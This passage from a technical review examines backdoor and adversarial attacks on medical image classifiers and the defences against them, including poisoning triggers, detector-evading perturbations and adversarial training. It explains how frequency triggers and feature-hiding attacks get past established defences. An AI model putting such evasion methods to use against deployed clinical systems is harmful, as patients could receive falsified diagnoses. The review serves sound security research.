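About 47 poisoned images were enough for almost complete control over the classifier, with no loss of clean accuracy. Poisoning 10% of the images added little control and made clean accuracy vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The images were small and the trigger took up a tenth of their width, like a square 32 pixels wide on a 299-pixel image, so these percentages may not hold for full-size X-rays.

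Abtahi and colleagues, who reviewed 41 security studies, go further and claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough for an attack, whatever the size of the training set. If so, collecting more clean data would not weaken the attack. However, they support this claim with a study that they list among work on language models, and the evidence for image classifiers is thinner. Tamang's results can't settle the question because the size of the training set didn't vary.

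### Searching the training data

A developer who holds the whole training set can search it for poisoned images. Tamang tested two established methods for doing this. Both rely on the fact that a pneumonia X-ray with a trigger and a genuinely normal X-ray produce different signals inside the network, even if the network classifies both as "normal".

Activation clustering uses these signals to split the images of each class into two groups. Because the method always finds two groups, even in clean data, Tamang's version flags the smaller one only if it makes up no more than 35% of the class. The spectral method finds the direction in which the signals within a class vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction.

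On PneumoniaMNIST, clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate and flagged nothing in clean data. The spectral method's AUC fell from 0.986 at 1% poisoning to 0.894 at 10%. Both methods failed when Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes. Clustering flagged no images and the spectral AUC was 0.545, close to guessing, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of images.

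Clustering failed because of the 35% limit. Each class starts with 10% of the photographs, so moving another 10% into the target class makes half of that class poisoned, and the poisoned half no longer counts as a minority. Tamang's simulated attacker did not plan to exceed the limit, but an attacker who knew about it could. On PneumoniaMNIST, where about a quarter of the images are normal, poisoning roughly 15% of the training set would be enough, though the loss of accuracy on clean images might reveal the attack.

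### Can a heat map reveal the trigger?

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in a DenseNet-121 network trained to detect 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14 images. Their triggers were black squares one to four pixels wide. They counted an attack as successful if the network gave the target disease a probability of at least 60% in a patient without it. The peak success rate during training was at least 99.9% for every trigger size. The AUC on clean images was 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.85 for the control.

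This experiment favoured the attacker. Nwadike and colleagues put triggers into 40% of the training images, far more than most insiders could add unnoticed. Using the best success rate reached during training also makes the attack look stronger, since the control scored 57% on the same measure. With a stricter threshold of 90% probability, the control fell to 27% while the attacks stayed above 99%, so the backdoors were real. The worst success rates during training were much lower for the two smallest triggers than for the larger ones.

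The study also measured how often an attacker could use the backdoor without attracting attention. With the trigger in one test image out of 100, the network's best AUC was 0.847, almost the same as with one in 1,000. With the trigger in half the test images, it was 0.662. A hospital that monitors only overall performance would therefore miss occasional use of the backdoor.

As a check, the team used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that most influenced the network's output. In the X-ray they show, the heat map centres on the lungs for the clean image, but moves to the breastbone when the trigger is placed there. A radiologist might well question a diagnosis of lung disease based on the breastbone. But the team didn't measure how often people reading the X-rays would notice, or examine triggers placed where a real sign of disease could be.

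Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, designed a trigger that leaves no mark in any one place. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude of each wave is its strength, and its phase is its position, which largely determines where edges and shapes appear. For the lowest frequencies only, the attack mixes the amplitudes Aₓ of the medical image with the amplitudes Aₜ of an everyday photograph:

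A′ = (1 − α) · Aₓ + α · Aₜ

It leaves the phase and the higher frequencies unchanged and converts the result back into an image. With α = 0.15, this slightly changes tones across the whole picture but keeps its shapes in place.

Feng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images for a ResNet-50 that sorts skin lesions into eight classes. The attack success rate was 99.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.2% without poisoning to 85.4%. At first, photographs other than the trigger also set off the backdoor in 83% of cases. The team then reduced this to 7% by training the network on further images mixed with other photographs and labelled correctly.

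An ordinary white patch worked just as well on the same network, with a success rate of 99.9%. The advantage of the frequency trigger was that it got past the defences:

- Fine-pruning removes neurons that respond little to clean images. Removing 40% of them cut the patch's success rate to below 10%, but the frequency trigger still worked more than 90% of the time after the team had removed 80%.
- Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that would push images into each class, and treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The patch scored 2.56 and the frequency trigger 1.26.
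- STRIP blends an incoming image with others and raises an alarm if the answer hardly ever changes. It could detect the patch but not the frequency trigger.
- Grad-CAM maps exposed the location of the patch. For the frequency trigger, they resembled those of a clean network.

All four defences existed before this attack, so the attackers could plan for them, and all four failed. The defences' developers had no chance to respond in this experiment, which covers only skin images.

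An attacker who controls the training process can also falsify the heat map. Fang and Choromanska, in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, added a term to the training objective so that the map changes when the trigger appears. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes an attack by Noppel and colleagues that changes the prediction but keeps the original map. An X-ray classifier with such a backdoor could correctly highlight the lungs and still give the attacker's chosen prediction. Noppel and colleagues worked with everyday objects and traffic signs, so they did not demonstrate this for X-rays, but their attack shows that a plausible heat map can't rule out a backdoor.

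### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that the choice of defence depends on what the defender can access. A hospital that downloads a model usually doesn't have its training images, so it can't search them for poisoned ones. It can fine-tune the model on its own trusted images, which it would probably do anyway to adapt the model to its patients.

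Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, tested whether fine-tuning on clean images removes a backdoor from COVID-Net, the open-source classifier that Takemoto's team had earlier attacked with universal perturbations. They split its 13,958 training images in half. As the attacker, they added a pale square of 5 × 5 pixels and a false label to 698 images in the first half, about 10% of it, and fine-tuned the model on that half. Then, as an innocent user, they fine-tuned the poisoned model on the clean half for 20 epochs.

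| Target class | Attack success, poisoned model | Clean accuracy, poisoned model | Attack success, after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.3% | 88.7% | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Pneumonia | 99.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| COVID-19 | 100% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 90.7% |

The original model had an accuracy of 94.3%, so a careful user might have noticed that the poisoned versions were worse. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy but removed only part of the backdoor. Each success rate includes the third of the test images that already belonged to the target class. If the model still classified those images correctly, the trigger changed its answer for about 40% to 71% of the others after fine-tuning. These figures are rough because each test set had only 150 images.

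Fine-tuning was much more effective against a backdoor meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a specific one, cutting its success rate from 86.7% to about 10%. Matsuo and Takemoto did not design their backdoors to survive fine-tuning, so an attacker who planned for it might do better.

Developers can adapt newer image-text models without retraining the whole network. In prompt learning, they train a short list of numbers that goes into the model along with the text, which gives attackers another place to plant a backdoor. *BAPLe++* (2026) studied such backdoors in four medical models on six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. Its defence, DePLe, which acts on the prompt, weakened the backdoors more consistently than simple transformations of the input image did and largely preserved accuracy on clean images.

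### Attacks on one group of patients

An attacker can poison training data by changing only the labels, without adding a trigger or altering any image. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, targeting patients of a chosen age or sex. They used 26,684 chest X-rays from a pneumonia detection competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). For each target group, they relabelled between 5% and 100% of the group's pneumonia images as "no finding" in the training and validation data, then trained a DenseNet-121 and tested it on correctly labelled images. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

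An overall score can hide such an attack if the group is small. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of pneumonia cases in every group, and children account for 5% of cases. If the attack makes it miss every child with pneumonia, the overall share of missed cases rises only from 20% to 24%. A developer could easily attribute the rise to chance or harder images.

To compare groups, Kulkarni and colleagues calculated the gap between the share of cases missed in the target group and the share missed overall. They fitted a logistic curve to this gap as the share of false labels increased, and used the slope, ν, as a measure of vulnerability. A positive ν means the gap grows as the attacker changes more labels. ν was 3.85 for patients aged up to 20 and 0.94 for those aged 40 to 60. It was 3.91 for women and 3.59 for men.

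The team concludes that the attack harms the target group without affecting overall performance, but ν does not establish this because it measures only the gap. The conclusion can be true for children. But if women make up half the pneumonia cases and the classifier starts to miss most of them, the overall score must also fall sharply.

The bias carried over to images from other hospitals, in the CheXpert and MIMIC collections. When the attack targeted patients aged 60 to 80, ν was 2.54 on the competition images, 2.45 on CheXpert and 2.41 on MIMIC. The attack on the youngest patients seemed to disappear in these two outside collections, with ν at −0.87 and −0.08, because they contain no children. An outside test can therefore miss an attack if it leaves out the group the attacker chose.

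The obvious way to check for poisoning aimed at one group of patients is to measure missed cases separately for each group, using labels the attacker could not have changed. This requires enough patients in each group. Kulkarni and colleagues left out their results for people over 80 because there were too few. The check also requires records of age and sex, which many datasets lack. Attackers may not need these records, because other studies have shown that networks can infer both from an X-ray.

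Kulkarni and colleagues tested no defences. They cite a related attack by Jha and colleagues, which combined false labels with triggers. Clustering and the original spectral method failed to stop that attack. SPECTRE, a later spectral method that uses more robust statistics, had moderate to high success against it.

### Checking where data and models come from

Abtahi and colleagues list records of data origin as a possible defence. A log of who supplied each image and label would help a developer trace poisoned examples and retrain without them. It would do less to prevent an attack by an insider, whose contributions would look legitimate. In federated learning, where hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images, no participant can inspect the others' data. Abtahi and colleagues add that privacy rules can make it harder to compare records across patients and institutions,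 a comparison that might reveal a pattern of errors.

They also propose running several models from different vendors, or from before and after an update, side by side and asking radiologists to review the cases on which the models disagree. Nobody has validated this defence in a clinic. In their hypothetical example, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain groups. They estimate from threat modelling that hospitals would often take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack.

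The defence also assumes that the models do not share a fault. If an attacker poisoned a public dataset or pretrained network that many developers use, models from different vendors could all contain the backdoor and agree on the wrong answer.

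## Why clinical classifiers are easily misled, and whether altered images can be detected

Most of the single-image attacks described earlier had a budget of two grey levels or more per pixel. Ma and colleagues looked for the smallest budget that still works. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for each of the three tasks that Finlayson and colleagues had used: detecting diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma. They ran four untargeted attacks with full access to the networks, using budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. The table shows accuracy at 1/255.

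| Attack | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.04% | 0% | 0.2% |

The team rescaled pixel values to between −1 and 1 but did not say whether the perturbation budget uses that scale. If it does, 1/255 is half a grey level; otherwise it is one full level.

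The X-ray classifier was poor even before the attack. Its AUC was only 0.61, so its 94% accuracy must have come largely from giving the more common answer. Its failure under attack is therefore weaker evidence that clinical classifiers are easily misled than the failures of the fundus and skin classifiers, whose AUCs were 0.82 and 0.79.

Ma and colleagues also trained X-ray networks with masses as a third class and nodules as a fourth. This table shows accuracy with a perturbation budget of 0.3/255, less than a third of a grey level.

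| Attack | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
| FGSM | 16.3% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| BIM | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

They conclude that classifiers with more classes are easier to attack. The FGSM results support this, although the networks with more classes were also less accurate before the attack. The stronger attacks leave too little accuracy for a useful comparison. The trend is not surprising, because an untargeted attack on a four-class classifier can succeed with any of three wrong answers.

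Saving an image as an ordinary 8-bit file would remove a change of a third of a grey level, because each pixel is rounded to a whole level. The attacker would need a file format with finer levels, or access to the image after the software has loaded it.

### Comparison with everyday photographs

Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, citing a budget of more than 8/255 for attacks on photographs. That figure comes from another team's targeted attacks. Ma and colleagues' own attacks were mostly on two-class classifiers and were untargeted, so they needed a smaller change because any wrong answer counted as a success. Photographs can also be attacked with a smaller budget than the one cited, since Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

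Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, attacked both Kermany X-rays and CIFAR-10 photographs. To succeed at least 95% of the time, the attacks needed a budget of at least 0.5/256 on the X-rays and 8/256 on the photographs, a sixteenfold difference. But the X-rays were 256 pixels wide and the photographs 32. By the rough rule for linear classifiers given earlier, an image eight times as wide needs an eighth of the budget, so image size alone could account for all but a factor of two. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes instead of two, which makes it harder to push an image into a chosen class.

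The same study found other signs that image size affects vulnerability. Three-dimensional CT scans of the brain, which contain many more values than an X-ray, were easier to attack than two-dimensional images. Halving their resolution in each direction made them clearly harder to attack.

Image size can't explain a difference from ImageNet, because Ma and colleagues used medical images of the same size as ImageNet photographs. Yao and colleagues compared medical and natural images using a stress test, in which the attack is designed to raise or lower the signals inside a ResNet-50 as far as possible instead of changing its answer. With a budget of 1/256, the signals moved further on fundus photographs and X-rays than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photographs. In an earlier paper, *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) reported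 that the average signal in one late layer rose from 0.38 to 2.05 on fundus photographs, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10.

This is the best evidence that clinical networks are more sensitive than others, though a large change inside a network does not necessarily mean a wrong diagnosis. Clinical networks are probably somewhat easier to attack, but nobody has measured the difference under the same conditions.

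### Scattered attention and a steep loss

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which concerns the images. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the loss responds to each pixel, and found that the sensitive area in some medical images was much larger than in photographs. They suggest that rich biological textures make the network respond to areas that may have nothing to do with the disease. An attacker then has more pixels that affect the score.

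The team calls this a partial answer because photographs can also be full of texture. It is also based on maps of a few example images, not a measurement across the datasets.

The explanation they consider more important concerns the network, and runs as follows:

1. In a middle layer of the network, medical images produced simple patterns, while photographs produced complex shapes. The diagnosis therefore seems to need only simple patterns.
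2. ResNet-50 was designed to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, so it has far more capacity than such a task requires.
3. An overly complex network trained on a simple task tends to have a steep loss surface, meaning that the loss rises sharply when the image changes slightly.
4. A very small perturbation is then enough to change the answer.

To examine the loss surface, they altered individual images in two directions at once:

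x′ = x + ε₁ · g + ε₂ · g′

Here g is the sign of the classifier's own gradient, and g′ is a direction computed from separately trained networks. The team increased ε₁ and ε₂ from 0 to 8/255 and plotted the loss for each combination. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs.

These plots confirm that the loss is steep, which is nearly the same as saying that small perturbations can fool the classifier. Every classifier in the study was a ResNet-50, so the plots don't establish that the network's size is the cause. Testing this would require training networks of several sizes on the same scans and comparing how large a perturbation is needed to fool each one. If size is the cause, developers could protect a classifier by choosing a smaller network.

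### Similar images with different diagnoses

Another possible cause is that clinical images are highly standardised. A chest X-ray shows the same organs from the same direction every time, and a healthy image may differ from a diseased one only by a faint patch. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measured this kind of closeness with a quantity they call label sharpness:

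K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

They computed K over all pairs among 1,000 images, half from each of two classes labelled 0 and 1. The numerator is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so K is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels.

The closest pair of images with different labels was typically about two and a half times closer together in seven collections of radiology images than in four collections of everyday images. K, which is inversely proportional to this distance, was typically about 0.00025 for the radiology collections and 0.0001 for the everyday ones. Networks trained on collections with a higher K were less robust to a range of attacks.

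This suggests a different reason for the steep loss. If two similar images have different labels, the network's output has to change quickly between them, whatever the network's size. But the evidence is a correlation across eleven collections that differ in many other ways. K also depends on a single pair of images, so one mislabelled scan could raise it considerably.

Standardisation may explain universal perturbations better than it explains single-image attacks. A pattern computed for one set of patients is more likely to work on others if their lungs or retinal layers appear in roughly the same place. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every image doesn't need this regularity.

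Pretraining on everyday photographs can help attacks transfer, as Bortsova and colleagues found, but it does not fully explain why these classifiers are easily misled either. White-box attacks also defeated the X-ray networks that Taghanaki and colleagues trained from scratch.

### Features that predict the disease but are easy to alter

The remaining explanation is that the network has learned features that are useful but fragile. A scan may contain faint patterns that predict the diagnosis well, even on new images, but people can't interpret them and a small perturbation can reverse them. Researchers call these nonrobust features.

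Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested this with a method that Ilyas and colleagues had developed for everyday photographs:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, choose a class at random. Use PGD, with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255, to make the network predict that class.
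3. Label the altered image with the chosen class, even if this is the wrong diagnosis.
4. Train a second network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new training set would look to a radiologist like ordinary scans with random labels. Only the perturbations link the images to their labels. If the second network classifies real scans better than chance, the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in those scans and predict the diagnosis.

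Mouton and colleagues used five MedMNIST collections, with the images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Two of the collections, OCTMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, come from the Kermany images. The second network did better than random guessing on all five. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. On PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of tissue in nine classes, it was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing.

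They also used adversarial training to discourage a network from relying on such features. On OCTMNIST, this lowered balanced accuracy on clean images from 82.9% to 72.6%. But on test images degraded with noise, blur, compression and similar changes, the adversarially trained network averaged 60.9%, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary one. The fragile features therefore helped only when the test images closely resembled the training images.

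Under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255, the ordinary networks had a balanced accuracy of almost 0%, although none of them had been pretrained. The adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74%, depending on the collection.

These results suggest that spare capacity is not the whole problem. If fragile features improve accuracy, a smaller network trained for accuracy will probably learn some of them too. But the results don't explain why clinical classifiers would be more vulnerable than others, because networks trained on photographs also learn such features. The balance between robust and fragile features may also differ in full-size scans.

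The explanations are compatible. When scans with different diagnoses look alike, faint patterns become more useful for telling them apart, and relying on those patterns can make a network's loss steep. The evidence for fragile features is the strongest because Mouton and colleagues tested their effect directly, while the other explanations are based on example images or correlations.

### How a detector reads the network's features

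A developer who can't prevent an attack may still be able to detect it. Each layer of a network converts the image into a list of numbers, called features. Real images of the same class tend to have similar features. The network assigns an adversarial example to that class too, but its features may differ from theirs. A detector measures how unusual an image's features are and flags the image if the result passes a threshold.

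Kernel density is a simple measure of this kind. For an image x that the network assigns to class k, it compares the features z(x) with the features of each of the n training images x′ in that class:

KD(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²/σ²)

Each term is close to 1 if the two lists are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart, and σ sets what counts as far. A low average means that few real images of the class have similar features.

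Ma and colleagues tested this detector and three others. One, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), estimates how many directions an image's nearest neighbours spread out in, using their distances from the image at every layer. The other two are classifiers trained to separate the features of altered and unaltered images: a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between the two groups using features rounded to coarse values.

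The team attacked images that the diagnostic networks had classified correctly, trained the detectors on about 80% of them and tested on the rest. The table shows the AUC against FGSM, then PGD.

| Detector | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.993, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| LID | 0.942, 0.995 | 0.784, 0.952 | 0.648, 0.927 |
| Random forest | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.987, 0.995 |
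| SVM, rounded features | 0.989, 0.999 | 0.876, 0.921 | 0.865, 0.955 |

The study's main result, an AUC above 0.98 against every attack, applies to only two of the four detectors, kernel density and the random forest. The best detectors still did much better than such detectors do on everyday photographs, where Ma and colleagues report that they often score below 0.80 against some attacks.

A detector trained on FGSM or PGD alone also had an AUC of 1.000 against the other attacks. But its training and test sets contained altered versions of the same images, so this result doesn't show that it would work on images from new patients.

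### Why ordinary attacks stand out

Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to the simplicity of medical features. Medical images activate only a small part of a network's deeper layers, so a distortion elsewhere in those layers stands out, whereas photographs activate a large part and a slight distortion changes little. Heat maps showed that the attack on a cat photograph moved the network's attention from the cat's ear to its face, while in medical images it moved attention from the diseased area to areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

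Yao and colleagues add a mathematical reason. Suppose a classifier has two classes, 0 and 1, and the attacker wants it to answer 1. The last layer multiplies each feature zᵢ by a weight wᵢ₀ for class 0 and wᵢ₁ for class 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to that feature is then

∂L/∂zᵢ = (1 − p₁) · (wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the probability of class 1. The first factor is always positive and the weights are fixed, so the sign never changes. If a feature has a weight of 0.5 for class 1 and 0.2 for class 0, every step of the attack tries to raise it, however high it already is. After many steps, the features can lie far outside the range found in real images.

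The derivation explains why ordinary attacks leave a trace, although with more than two classes it holds for only some of the features. Because it applies equally to photographs, it does not explain why the trace is clearer in medical images. In the stress test, the features of medical images moved further than those of photographs for the same change in the image, which explains the difference.

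The argument also reveals a weakness in the detectors. PGD keeps raising the loss after the diagnosis has changed, but an attacker does not need to push the features that far.

### Attacks that keep the features normal

Yao and colleagues designed an attack that changes the diagnosis and hides the trace at the same time. They first record the features of real images in the target class at every layer and describe them as a set of clusters, each with a centre and a spread. They then add a term to the attack's usual loss:

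L(θ, x, target) + Σₗ (λₗ/2) · (fₗ − μₗ)ᵀ Σₗ⁻¹ (fₗ − μₗ)

The first Σₗ is a sum over layers. For layer l, fₗ is the altered image's list of features, μₗ is the centre of the best-fitting cluster, Σₗ⁻¹ is the inverse of a matrix describing that cluster's spread, and λₗ is the layer's weight. The added term is small when the features lie near the centre of a cluster of real images. Each step of the attack lowers the total, which moves the classifier's answer towards the target class and the features towards values typical of that class.

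The team tested the method on fundus photographs, brain CT scans and the Kaggle copy of the Kermany X-rays. The table shows detection AUCs for PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 1/256, first without the hiding term and then with it. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features are from the average for real images, relative to their spread.

| Detector | Fundus, plain | Fundus, hidden | X-ray, plain | X-ray, hidden |
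|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.994 | 0.734 | 1.000 | 0.823 |
| LID | 0.996 | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.491 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.042 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SVM | 0.998 | 0.231 | 1.000 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1.000 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.337 |

The hidden attack still changed the diagnosis for 99.5% of the fundus photographs and 90.9% of the X-rays. With the threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered X-rays, kernel density caught half of the hidden attacks. None of the other four detectors in the table caught more than 1.5%.

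An AUC near 0 means that the detector consistently rates altered images as more normal than real ones, because the attack pulls their features so close to the average. A defender who knew this could still detect them by flagging images whose features are unusually close to the average. The attacker could respond by stopping at an ordinary distance from the average, which would move the AUC towards 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

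This attacker knew the classifier's weights but not which detector was in use. An attacker who knows the detector can evade it more effectively. On X-rays, an attack aimed specifically at the kernel density detector lowered its AUC to 0.582, compared with 0.708 for the general method in the same test. But the neural network detector caught this specific attack easily, with an AUC of 0.956, so keeping the choice of detector secret has some value.

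Yao and colleagues also gave the attacker only the classifier's architecture and the same training images, and raised the budget to 4/256. On X-rays, the hiding term lowered the Mahalanobis AUC from 0.954 to 0.859 for ResNet-50, but from 0.892 to 0.086 for VGG-16. It also reduced the attack success rate, from 86% to 76% for ResNet-50 and from 98% to 89% for VGG-16.

To describe the clusters, the attacker needs real images of the target class. These are easy to get if the classifier was trained on the public Kermany images, but would be harder to get if it was trained on a hospital's private scans.

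### Adding noise to expose an attack

A detector can also measure how a classifier's output changes under noise, without using the classifier's internal features. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) tested this on radiology and eye images in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. They use "directional attack" to mean a targeted attack.

The detector runs the classifier on an image, adds random noise and runs it again. It repeats the noisy run eight times and takes the median change in the predicted probability. If this change is more than twice the standard deviation seen with unaltered images, the detector flags the image. The noise usually had a standard deviation of 0.03, or about eight grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. The FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.01.

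The experiments used the Kermany X-rays, fundus photographs and brain MRI scans, with three pretrained networks and four attacks. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the unaltered ones. For ResNet on the X-rays, the figures were 99.1% and 2.5%.

These averages leave out failed attacks and images that the network had misclassified before any attack. With all 624 test X-rays included for ResNet, the detector caught 86.1%. Missing a failed attack does little harm, so the lower figure understates how useful the detector would be.

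A bigger concern is that the pair stopped each attack as soon as the diagnosis changed, which left the image just across the decision boundary, where noise can easily push it back. An attacker who continued until the network was confident in the wrong answer might be harder to catch. In the linear classifier of the earlier worked example, noise of this strength would typically move the score by only 0.09, too little to undo the attack, which moved it by 3.5. The method must therefore depend on the curved boundaries of real networks.

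Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that the random noise makes one impossible, but this is doubtful. An attacker could add random noise to many copies of the image, average the gradients and look for a perturbation that works on most copies. The same approach already produces adversarial patches that work at random positions and angles. The 94.8% figure therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector or ignore it.

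### How many alarms would be real

The detector caught 98.0% of altered images and wrongly flagged 1.8% of unaltered ones when the two researchers kept only the 429 X-rays on which ResNet was most accurate and confident, and chose the threshold by hand. Altered images are presumably very rare in practice, so nearly all the alarms from even a detector this good would be false.

Suppose a detector catches 98% of altered images and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. A hospital processes 100,000 images a year, and an attacker has altered one of them. The detector will probably catch that image. It will also raise an alarm on 2% of the remaining 99,999, which is about 2,000 images. The probability that a given alarm is real is

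0.98 / (0.98 + 2,000) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Staff would see five or six false alarms a day and perhaps one real one a year, and they would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. None of these studies used enough images to measure a rate that low. Ma and colleagues tested their X-ray detectors on fewer than 1,700 unaltered images. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,700 images, its true false alarm rate could be nearly 0.2%, which would mean almost 200 false alarms for each real one.

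Yao and colleagues used their measure of unusual features to detect artificial lesions they had added to clean images, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.997. A detector that responds to unusual features may therefore also raise more false alarms on genuine scans from patients with rare diseases.

The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) points out that detectors only separate altered images from unaltered ones. An alarm doesn't supply the correct diagnosis, so someone still has to read the scan. Asking a clinician to check an extra 2% of images may be practical where software otherwise works alone, provided that nobody treats an alarm as proof of tampering.

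Detectors are more useful when there is already reason to suspect tampering. If an insurer audits 10,000 images from a clinic that has altered 1% of them, the same detector will flag 98 of the 100 altered images and 198 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, so about a third of the flagged images will have been altered.

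## Training on adversarial examples

A detector can raise an alarm, but the classifier behind it still gets the altered image wrong. Adversarial training tries to make the classifier get it right. The developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct diagnosis for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

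The inner problem is the attacker's search for the most damaging perturbation, described earlier. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights θ that keep the worst-case loss low on average over the training images.

### One training step

Each step of training solves both problems roughly:

1. Take a batch of training images, say 32 X-rays, with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image.
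3. Feed the altered images to the network and compute the loss against the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the network gives pneumonia a probability of 88% on the original image and 18% on the attacked version. Ordinary training would hardly change the weights for this image, because the network already gets it right, but adversarial training would change them a lot, because it uses the attacked version, which the network gets wrong.

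Adversarial training needs new perturbations at every step because each step changes the weights for which the previous ones were computed. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) first retrained their network on adversarial examples made for its previous version, but it did not become more robust. It improved only when they generated the examples during training.

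Adversarial training is slow because each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. A ten-step attack therefore multiplies the computation by about eleven. An FGSM attack only doubles it, but trains the network on weaker adversarial examples. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that adversarial training of a skin lesion classifier took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training, which fits a one-step attack better than one with many steps. It also reports a 12% loss of clean accuracy and a 58% fall in attack success, but these figures are hard to use because the paper gives neither the perturbation budget nor the number of steps.

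### Why clean accuracy can fall

The linear classifier shows where the loss comes from. Suppose one pixel is on average three grey levels brighter in pneumonia X-rays than in normal ones. This difference is weak evidence of pneumonia, so ordinary training gives the pixel a positive weight. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to two levels can darken this one by two in pneumonia X-rays and brighten it by two in normal ones. The pixel is then on average one level darker in pneumonia X-rays than in normal ones, so its positive weight favours the wrong diagnosis.

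Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, and the classifier loses the evidence on unaltered images too. With a perturbation budget of ε, the classifier tends to use only the pixels that differ by more than 2ε between the classes. Deep networks are more complicated, but Mouton and colleagues saw the same kind of loss on OCTMNIST, where adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy by ten points.

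TRADES, a variant from 2019, lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max D(p(x), p(x + δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here p(x) is the network's list of probabilities for image x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in these probabilities, whether or not the original prediction was right, and β sets the weight of this term.

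Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the altered one. The first term is 0.11, and

D = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

The second term is about twice the first when β = 1 and about 13 times the first when β = 6, a common choice. At β = 6, training therefore focuses mainly on keeping the classifier's answer stable. A simpler compromise is to average the ordinary loss on the clean and attacked versions of each image. Most of the medical studies below that give their formula use a mixture of this kind.

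### Chest X-rays

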